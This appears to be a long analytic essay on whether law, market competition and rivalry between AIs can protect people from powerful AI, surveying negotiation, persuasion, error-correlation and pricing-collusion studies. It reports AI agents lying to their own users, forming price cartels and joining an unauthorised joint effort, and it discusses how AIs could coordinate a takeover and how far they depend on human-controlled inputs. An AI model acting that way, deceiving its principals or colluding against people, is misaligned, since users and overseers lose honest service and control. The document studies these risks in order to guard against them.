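*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post written in response to Hanson, explains how law could bind parties much stronger than the people it protects. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law prevents this when a very large group commits in advance to siding with whoever is attacked, so that anyone who tries to dominate a weaker party faces the rest of the group. People wouldn't need much strength of their own, but most of the world's power would have to stay committed to the law. If AIs held most of that power, the enforcers would mostly be AIs.

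The post gives two reasons why this commitment might hold even among agents with no human feelings. A group that wants to break away has to recruit a majority without being caught, and everyone it approaches risks punishment for joining, or even for not reporting the plan. If the group succeeds, its members must live with the precedent that a majority can rob a minority. Compassion and conformity may also help keep human societies stable, but AIs might have less of either. To judge how much those traits matter, the author suggests looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. They often suffer terribly, but the author believes, without having studied it closely, that they usually fare much better than they would without law.

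The number of powerful AIs matters as well. Three AIs with as much power as the rest of the world could organise a takeover far more easily than millions of weaker ones. But Yudkowsky expects AIs to be able to verify each other's intentions. If they could, even millions might manage a takeover, because those recruiting others would run much less risk of betrayal.

According to the post on uncaring AI, the worst danger is an obvious dividing line that shows everyone where the law might stop applying. It is hard to think of a clearer line than the one between people and machines. Each AI can expect the others to take the same side, so they can act together without conspiring. They also have less reason to fear the precedent, because an AI that helps to rob humans may be fairly confident that the robbery will stop there, whereas it might wonder who would be next if the victims were left-handed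 people.

The author therefore hopes for a great variety of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine, and for friendships and trade between people and AIs. Above all, the author wants people and AIs to have the same laws. Hanson gave similar advice in 1994 about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. He warned against banishing uploads to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Current law treats every AI as property, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal would reduce this legal separation by letting AIs and people sue each other in the same courts.

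A law that applies equally to people and AIs is not enough to protect people if AIs can rewrite it. They could ruin people without robbing anyone or mentioning people in the law. Suppose the resources that sustain the cook were taxed at three meals an hour, whoever owned them. An AI that used them to produce five meals an hour would have two left, but the cook, who produces two, would go into debt and eventually lose her kitchen. An exemption for human homes would save her, and Smith's limits on data centres might, but either would mean that the law again treated people and machines differently.

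## Whether people have real alternatives and can judge between them

Competition protects the woman with savings to invest only if she has other AIs to switch to and can tell when she should switch. In late 2026 she has many alternatives, but it is much less certain that she could tell when to use them.

### The alternatives in late 2026

No model currently stays ahead for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. Some of those changes may be a developer overtaking its own earlier model, and the index measures ability but does not measure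 loyalty. Still, a developer that treated its customers badly could not count on being the only one with a good model.

She could also run an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can use because its developer publishes the numbers that make it up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, May 2026) reports that the best of these had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, and compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up.

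The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. The best open-weight models also need more hardware than most people own. Open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

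An open-weight model on a user's own computer improves her bargaining position even if it is a year behind the leading models, because nobody can take it away. The developer of a closed model can raise its price, change how it behaves, refuse to serve her or retire it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. After many paying customers complained, it brought GPT-4o back for them. A user with her own copy of an open-weight model can fall back on it if she and a developer can't agree, so no developer can leave her worse off than she would be with that copy. But developers could stop publishing new open-weight models, and hers would then keep falling further behind.

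Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 was developed in the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A customer in Brazil can choose between several companies, but the US government could cut her off from all of the best models at once.

Switching also takes money and time. Suppose a rival manager would earn the woman £200 a year more, but moving would cost her £500, counting tax and the value of the time she would spend explaining her plans to a new AI. If she is looking only two years ahead, she should stay. Her current manager can earn her up to £250 a year less than its rival without giving her a reason to leave. This margin grows as an AI builds up knowledge of her that she can't take with her, and shrinks if developers have to let customers export their records. Someone who always wanted the leading model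 would have to switch about seven times a year, so most people will sensibly settle for less.

How much that matters depends on what she uses the AI for. Last winter's model is good enough to draft her letters, but if the AI negotiates for her, what she gets may depend on how capable it is compared with the other side's agent.

### An experiment with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Its AI, Claude, asked them what they wanted to buy and sell. Then, for a week, a Claude agent traded on each person's behalf in the company's messaging system, posting advertisements, haggling and closing deals without consulting anyone.

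Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know about this difference. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their things and exchanged them. One man's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

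In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four markets, Opus agents on average sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The mean price was about $20, so each difference is more than a tenth of the mean price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

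The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. Anthropic also showed participants what they would have bought and sold in each of the four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

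The responses of those 28 people can't settle whether customers recognise a better agent. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the same model for the usual test to rule out chance. If 60 per cent of all people would prefer the Opus result, a sample of this size would detect that preference only about 15 per cent of the time. The 11 also weren't necessarily mistaken, since someone might reasonably prefer paying a little too much for a lamp she wanted to getting a bargain on one she didn't want.

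In another way, though, the participants' task was easier than an ordinary customer's. They could compare four versions of the same week side by side, while the woman with savings sees only what her own manager did. If a price difference of more than a tenth is hard to spot even with that comparison, she is unlikely to notice one without it.

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents. They traded small things with colleagues, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Three of the markets were hypothetical. Anthropic adds that the price differences may be overestimated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities in the first place. Most importantly, Haiku was less able than Opus, but it was not working for somebody else. An agent that quietly favoured a sponsor might be harder to detect than one that haggled badly, because it could choose deals that looked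 good.

### Does a more capable agent get a better deal?

Earlier simulations also found that stronger models negotiate better deals, but that shops gain more from this than customers. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over the prices of real electronics, vehicles and property. Stronger models generally won larger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. All nine models are now out of date, but if this asymmetry persists, a customer can't fully protect herself by paying for a better agent, because the shop would gain more by upgrading its own.

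More recent work suggests that the most capable agent does not always win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a supply contract, and only the buyer knew the level of demand. Capability mainly affected how much value the two sides created together. When the best models negotiated with each other, they captured 98.9 per cent of the available gains before counting the cost of delay, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest group. The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, which the best models never did.

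How the buyer and seller divided the gains depended more on which company made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model was the worst at selling to rival companies' best models, keeping 27 per cent of the gains.

These results are compatible with Project Deal, where both models came from the same developer. Liang and Xu also found that a better model got more when they compared models from a single developer. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and the smaller GPT-5 mini got 35.2 per cent. But someone choosing between developers could pick the most intelligent model on the market and still get one that negotiates poorly.

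She may be able to make up for this with instructions. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the split depended most on patience, meaning how much each agent was told it would lose from delay. This fits Rubinstein's bargaining model and suggests that a user could raise her bargaining weight by telling her agent to act more patiently than she feels. However, the agents in the study knew each other's patience from their instructions, while a real counterpart would have to be convinced of it. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

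Agents can also understand the other side's priorities and still fail to benefit from it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, they gave one agent a ranked list of what the other side cared about. When only the seller had this list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities, but they tended to satisfy those priorities without asking for enough in return.

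This is mildly reassuring for a customer who worries that a shop's AI has too much information about her, but less so if her own agent is just as accommodating. The main experiments used a single model from 2025, with a check against one other. The weakness doesn't look permanent, since a company that sold through such agents would have a strong reason to train it away.

She also couldn't rely on a single ranking to choose an agent. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with over 1.4 million, more than any other model, but came 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet earned only a middling profit. Human fund managers are similarly hard to judge, because their returns in a good year are weak evidence of the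 risks they took. The benchmark comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also entered its own models, so its rankings need independent confirmation.

### What a user learns from her own agent

A user could try to keep control by staying in touch with her agent while it negotiates. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, using eight models. In some runs, the agent received only a description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

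On average, a user's side received a 13.7 per cent higher payout when she was present. About half of this gain remained if she contributed only in a first conversation and then answered every question with a reply such as "I'll leave it to you". If she gave such answers from the start, the gain disappeared. The gain came from the information she supplied, so a short, careful briefing may help considerably.

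But with the user present, the agent could also mislead her, and in 14.3 per cent of games agents misbehaved towards their own users. An agent might report an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, claim to have sent a counteroffer that it never sent, or invent a deadline to get her approval. Misbehaviour towards the other side also roughly doubled. These problems persisted even when the user gave only neutral answers.

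Pan and colleagues found no correlation between this behaviour and the payouts. People therefore can't rely on results to judge an agent, because one that lies to its user may do as well for her as an honest one, at least until its lies matter. The exact rate is uncertain because some of the false reports probably came from honest confusion, and a language model both played the user and classified the misconduct. A real person could catch many of these lies by reading the whole negotiation, but few would bother, since avoiding that work is much of the reason to have an agent.

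### When an AI chooses between offers

An agent may choose as well as negotiate. Microsoft researchers tested how well current models do this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Each customer's agent searched for a business such as a restaurant, asked about prices and facilities, and paid for one of the offers it received.

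Some agents came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did less well with an ordinary search, and often worse still when it returned more results. Raising the number of results from three to 100 cut the total benefit to customers by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

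The agents also chose hastily. They accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. They suspect this is partly why more choice did harm, since an agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them.

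In the drug example, B's AI offered the user honest advice because she would compare it with what A's AI was offering. If an agent takes the first acceptable offer without comparing, a rival gains more by answering quickly than by offering something better, so a market with hundreds of competitors could still have very little useful competition.

Developers can probably fix much of this. An agent could wait for five offers before picking one, and newer models may already do better. Resistance to manipulation already varied a lot between models in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost never misled by fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in a restaurant's description, while some smaller models sent nearly all their payments to businesses that used hidden commands. People with cheap agents could therefore be the easiest to exploit, even in a market where the best agents choose well.

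### Candidates that can out-argue the chooser

The theorem about competing advisers assumes that the user already knows how each AI behaves, so nothing a candidate says about itself can sway her. In practice, she would probably talk to the candidates, and AIs have become very good at changing people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most of the debaters later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the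 AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average change in people's views (points) | AI's lead over this group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

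The AIs won mainly by saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AIs were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Whether people thought the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

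She can be persuaded by arguments like these and still choose her AI freely. A doctor who explains the evidence clearly also persuades, and the patient is better off for it. But false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. If so, the fact that a candidate won her over tells her very little about whether it will serve her, and her choice, though voluntary, might protect her no better than picking at random.

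The experiments don't show that competing AIs would sway people this much. Each person heard only one side, whereas a rival AI would have a strong incentive to point out a competitor's false claims. The experiments also concerned political opinions and a donation of up to £1, and people may be harder to persuade when their savings are at stake. Among those whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

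She can take advantage of both the fading and the AIs' dependence on volume. She could ask every candidate for a short written pitch, wait a few weeks before deciding, and keep the right to change her mind. Or she could refuse to talk to the candidates and look only at their fees and records. These steps don't help much with a decision she can't reverse, such as giving an AI permanent control of her money, and they don't help at all with a manager she has already hired, which can talk to her every day.

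### Asking another AI for advice

She could have an AI of her own check the candidates' claims and advise her. It could read 300-word messages as fast as the candidates write them and look up every fact. But she would have to choose the adviser too, and it might be biased or easily fooled.

Suppose a person is choosing between two managers, only one of whom is loyal, and would pick the loyal one 55 per cent of the time on her own. An honest adviser would recommend the loyal manager 90 per cent of the time, and a disloyal adviser never would. Following the advice improves her chances only if the adviser is more than 61 per cent likely to be honest, because 0.61 × 0.9 is about 0.55. If she can't judge advisers any better than managers, following the advice may leave her worse off.

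She may be able to judge advisers better. An adviser needs no power over her money, so a company that sells only advice has less to gain from misleading her. She can test an adviser on past cases where it is now known which manager cheated. One good adviser can help with many decisions, so it is worth choosing carefully. She could also run an open-weight model at home, where no developer could alter it after she had tested it.

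An adviser at home would also be weaker than the AIs it was judging, and the smaller models in Microsoft's market were among those that were misled by the fake awards. Even a strong adviser might misreport what it found, as the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments sometimes did. An adviser that shared a manager's faults would probably not notice them.

However, she does not have to do all the judging herself. A consumer organisation could send every manager hundreds of invented customers with identical needs and publish how each manager treated them. No individual could afford such a test, and it would reveal a slant invisible in any single account. It would work less well if the managers could recognise the invented customers and treat them better.

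### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tested whether people given a choice between loyal and disloyal agents would find the loyal ones. An experiment could test this by offering people several agents to do their household shopping with real money for six months. Half the agents would be loyal, and the other half would secretly favour a sponsor's products by a known amount. People could switch agents whenever they liked.

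One group would see only each agent's fees and past results. A second group could also talk to the agents before choosing. A third group could also consult an AI adviser, but they would have to choose it from several, some of which would secretly work for the same sponsors. If people chose blindly, about half of them would end up with a loyal agent. With about 200 people in each group, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent.

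The researchers should also measure whether disloyalty is profitable, because competition can work even if most customers notice nothing. Suppose a slanted agent earns its sponsor an extra £10 from every customer who stays, but loses £100 for every customer who leaves. Slanting becomes unprofitable once more than one customer in eleven leaves because of it. A few watchful customers could then protect all the others, unless the agent could tell who was watchful and cheat only the rest. To test for this, the researchers would need to compare how the same agent treated people who checked its work and people who never did.

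If people with advisers found loyal agents far more often than people without them, even though some advisers were corrupt, that would strongly support the idea that AIs can help people choose between AIs. If people who talked to the candidates did worse than those who saw only the records, the best advice would be to choose an agent from its record, without talking to it.

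## Whether rival AIs have different faults and remain rivals

Even a user who judges AIs well gains little from choosing between them if they would all fail her in the same way. The guarantee that Collina and colleagues proved depends on the AIs' biases canceling out, which can't happen with a bias they all share.

Suppose the woman with savings can buy a plain fund, worth 6 to her, or a complicated one, worth 5. She can't tell which suits her better, so she will buy whichever her adviser recommends. Three AIs value the plain fund exactly as she does, but each likes the complicated one for its own reasons.

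| | Plain fund | Complicated fund |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 6 | 5 |
| First AI | 6 | 7 |
| Second AI | 6 | 8 |
| Third AI | 6 | 9 |

All three AIs recommend the complicated fund. None gains by exposing the others, because she would then buy the plain fund, which all three like less. Under any weighted mix of their values, the complicated fund scores between 7 and 9, so adding a fortieth AI with the same preference would not help her.

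A fourth AI that valued the complicated fund at only 3 would help, because its bias would cancel the first AI's. But it would help only if it remained a rival, and the other three could afford to pay it to keep quiet, as A's AI could in the drug example.

### How often different AIs make the same mistake

The largest studies of shared faults use multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picking.

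*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different developers. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Its measure adjusts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. If the trend continues, AIs will become worse at catching one another's mistakes as they become more accurate.

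A newer study suggests that the choice of AIs still matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They used a compression program, which shortens text by finding patterns in it, to estimate how much structure each pair of models shared in their writing. Then they checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more than chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar.

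A user could therefore roughly halve this problem, but not eliminate it, by picking AIs that write differently. Comparing the meaning of their answers would not have helped, because shared failure was almost the same whether or not a pair's answers had similar meanings. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of dissimilar models makes better decisions.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so errors can correlate even when forecasts don't. If half the events occurred, and two people guessed independently at random with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of about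 0.86.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection. Two students who have never met may both miss the hardest questions in an exam and choose the same trick answers. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty and each wrong answer's appeal, much of the excess agreement in the multiple-choice data disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had doubted that difficulty explained their trend, because they found that mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

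Jo and colleagues also show why their result doesn't prove that the models are independent. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, these seemed unrelated, but the similarity appeared once they added other companies' models. Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models miss it, so a fault shared by every model on the market would go undetected, because the questions it affects would simply look hard.

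If every AI gives the same wrong answer, the user gets bad advice whether the question was hard or the AIs all learned from the same websites. The cause does affect what she should expect later, because better AIs should answer more hard questions correctly but might keep a bias they all learned in training.

A bigger difference between this evidence and the example of the funds is that exams show what AIs don't know, while the three AIs in the example had identified the fund that suited her and were trying to get her to buy the other. AIs could make the same mistakes in chemistry and still favour different sponsors. If each developer's AI promotes that developer's own products, the biases may well cancel out. But all developers gain when people rely more on AIs, and none has an obvious commercial reason to correct advice that encourages this.

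### When AIs judge other AIs

Shared faults matter most if the woman relies on one AI to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, though the Llama model did considerably better on the multiple-choice version.

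Agreement between several AIs is also weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was too small to rule out coincidence.

Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, a bias that rival AIs may also share. If all the advisers the woman can choose from have it, a human financial planner who writes her own proposal will be at a disadvantage with each of them, and the woman won't fix that by switching advisers.

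Sellers can exploit a common bias like this without conspiring. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which sellers and their host platforms each learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Their strategies complemented each other without any agreement, and consumers lost out.

### Copies, one developer's models and rivals' models

The protection a user gets from having several AIs depends partly on how the AIs are related. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who use AIs to rank applicants. Every employer had the same vacancy and interviewed the top quarter of its list. If all the employers used one model, their lists would be identical, and 75 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 employers each ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent would get none.

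When each of 20 employers used a model picked at random from a pool made by five developers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been unsuitable. The share was somewhat higher when employers used a mix of models from one company, but it was much closer to 20 per cent than to the share when they all used a single model. Most of the benefit came from using different models, and less came from using different developers.

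The multiple-choice results are similar. After allowing for accuracy, pairs of models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on one leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the other. Switching to a different company's model can also gain a user almost nothing. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

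Ownership probably matters more for rivalry. A developer can direct all its models towards the same goal, so two of them may act as one party, as Mohseni warned, even if their mistakes differ. Models from different developers at least start with owners who compete for customers.

Copies of one model can also be rivals. In Project Deal, copies of Claude haggled with one another because each was working for a different person. They would probably stay rivals as long as their goals came from the people instructing them. But if one copy had also acquired a goal of its own in training, every copy would have it, and they could act as a single party without negotiating.

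### Sellers that keep prices high

The best evidence on whether AIs remain rivals comes from simulated markets. Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs could learn to charge high prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to the high price. But these programs needed long and costly training, so it was doubtful that businesses would use them.

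Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-term profit and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price cuts. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't talk, and weren't told that the competitor was an AI. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

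Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions repeatedly stressed long-term profit, profits came close to those of a monopolist. When they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To see why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning from another run that warned against price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. A later version of the paper reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the firms use different kinds of pricing agent.

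In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested mixed markets more thoroughly, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four firms each sold a product that cost 1 to make. The price would be 1.33 under full competition and 2.05 if the firms acted as a single monopolist. Lee tested every possible market with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four models, and ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds.

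| Four copies of | Share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the firms captured |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT agents' failure to collude didn't help their customers, because the agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Those prices drove buyers away, so the agents earned no extra profit.

Mixing models from different developers did not reliably restore competition. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with copies of one model. Compared with single-model markets of the same models, mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive, because Gemini started with the highest prices, and those that included Claude were less collusive. But the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

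The sellers still competed to some extent even when prices were high. The others charged a few cents less than Gemini and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. This competition helped buyers little, since they still paid far more than the competitive price.

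Lee's figures show why an agent might not undercut its rivals. If all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others then return to competitive pricing, it earns 0.08 a round, 0.12 less than before the cut. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to make the price cut unprofitable. Collina and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this situation, because in their model each AI commits once to how it will behave and has no later rounds in which to punish a rival.

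Lee cites some evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Lee also describes the experiments in *Institutional AI*, in which AI agents acting as firms chose how much to produce. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude made no difference, but an outside system that enforced the rule did.

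When agents can talk, they may collude openly. In a simulated auction described in the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. They had been told only to maximise profit. One agent proposed that all sellers ask the same price in the next round and that nobody undercut it.

These experiments show that AIs can cooperate at people's expense without reading one another's code or even talking. But each agent was doing its job by seeking high profits for its firm, so the experiments don't show AIs siding with one another against the people they work for. The woman's five managers could keep their fees high in the same way and still handle her money honestly, whereas they would have to betray her to join a plot to steal it.

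### Cooperation beyond prices

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AIs, reported that many agents under test had joined a common unauthorised effort. This is worrying for anyone who hopes AIs will check one another, although the agents came from OpenAI rather than from competing developers.

The agents don't seem to have cooperated out of loyalty. One reasoned that helping another agent would not benefit its own task, but that the group might produce something they could all use. An agent that thinks like this has not adopted the other's goal, and it may stop helping once it has nothing to gain. Developers mostly train each agent to succeed at its own task, and when several agents work together, one usually directs the others. Developers could train copies of an agent to regard themselves as one individual, but an outsider might easily deceive such copies by posing as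 one of them.

This is good evidence that AIs don't automatically help one another, but weaker evidence that they won't form an alliance, because Yudkowsky's staples and paperclips AIs also cooperate purely out of self-interest. Designers who follow Drexler's advice would try to give such agents little incentive or opportunity to cooperate.

People could also keep AIs divided by offering a potential ally more than the other AIs offer, but a bargaining experiment suggests that people may be reluctant to do so. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, though all were human.

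In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those labelled as human. When a player labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, the first offer gave the opponent labelled as human 3.3 points on average and the one labelled as AI 2.4. Players labelled as AI were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. They also earned less when all three players agreed.

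Every player was human, so the experiment can't show how AIs would respond to such offers. Real AIs might accept them, but an AI that could get half from another AI would have little reason to join people who regularly offered it less. Describing an AI as a person's representative barely changed the gap, so someone who sends an agent to bargain in a group may also get a worse deal because the agent is labeled an AI.

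### What would settle the question

To find out whether AIs have different faults, researchers could study a few hundred decisions between two options, such as two investments or two schools. Six AIs from different developers would estimate how much better one option was for a particular person. That person would then learn the full consequences and give their own rating. If each AI were equally likely to overrate or underrate an option, independently of the others, all six would err in the same direction only about 3 per cent of the time.

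A much higher figure would mean that choosing between the AIs often couldn't help her. But the AIs might err together only because her tastes are unusual enough to surprise any adviser, so the researchers should also ask six human advisers. If the AIs erred together much more often than the humans did, the AIs would share a fault. If they didn't, and this remained true as AIs became more capable, the hope that their biases cancel out would be far more credible.

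Testing whether AIs remain rivals requires a different experiment. Researchers could give one AI a chance to profit by cheating a user, then give a second AI evidence of the cheating and offer it a reward for reporting it. The first AI could offer the second a payment to keep quiet. The researchers would vary the payment and the reward, and run the test with copies of one model, with different models from one developer, and with models from different developers. The AIs would have to believe that the situation was real.

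If AIs usually reported the cheat when reporting paid better, people could keep them divided by paying enough. If AIs from different developers kept quiet even then, that would be strong evidence that AIs side with one another. Silence only among copies would suggest that people should never rely on one copy to check another. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation, because Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate reliably only once they are far more capable than people.

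## How far AIs and institutions still depend on people, and on which people

People lose leverage as AIs come to need them less, so Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AIs depend on people as well as how capable the AIs are. People still supply or control nearly everything an AI runs on, but an AI company could get whatever most of them supply from somebody else.

| Input | Who could withhold it | What could replace it |
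|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers, if enough of them strike together | AI software and robots |
| Research | A small number of specialists | AIs that do research |
| Chips | Chipmakers, the companies that equip them, and their governments | Rival suppliers, or factories that AIs run |
| Power | Utilities, and the officials who approve grid connections | Private power stations |
| Land | Owners and planning authorities | Sites in a more willing country |
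| Money | Investors and customers | Trade between AI companies, or AIs' own earnings |
| Legal authority | Legislatures, courts and officials | AIs that draft, interpret and enforce rules |
| Consent | Voters, soldiers and the public, if they refuse to cooperate | Surveillance and automated security forces |

An AI that could replace seven of these inputs might still depend completely on the eighth. For example, a data centre with its own robots and researchers stops without electricity.

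The inputs also differ in how quickly losing them would affect an AI. A grid operator could stop a data centre within seconds, but a chip embargo would leave the AI with all the chips it already had. If a fifth of the original chips failed each year, the AI would still have 80 per cent of them after one year, 40 per cent after three and none after five. Its independence from chip suppliers would be close to 1 over a month and close to 0 over five years. People who could keep up an embargo for only a month would get little leverage from it, even though no AI can run without chips.

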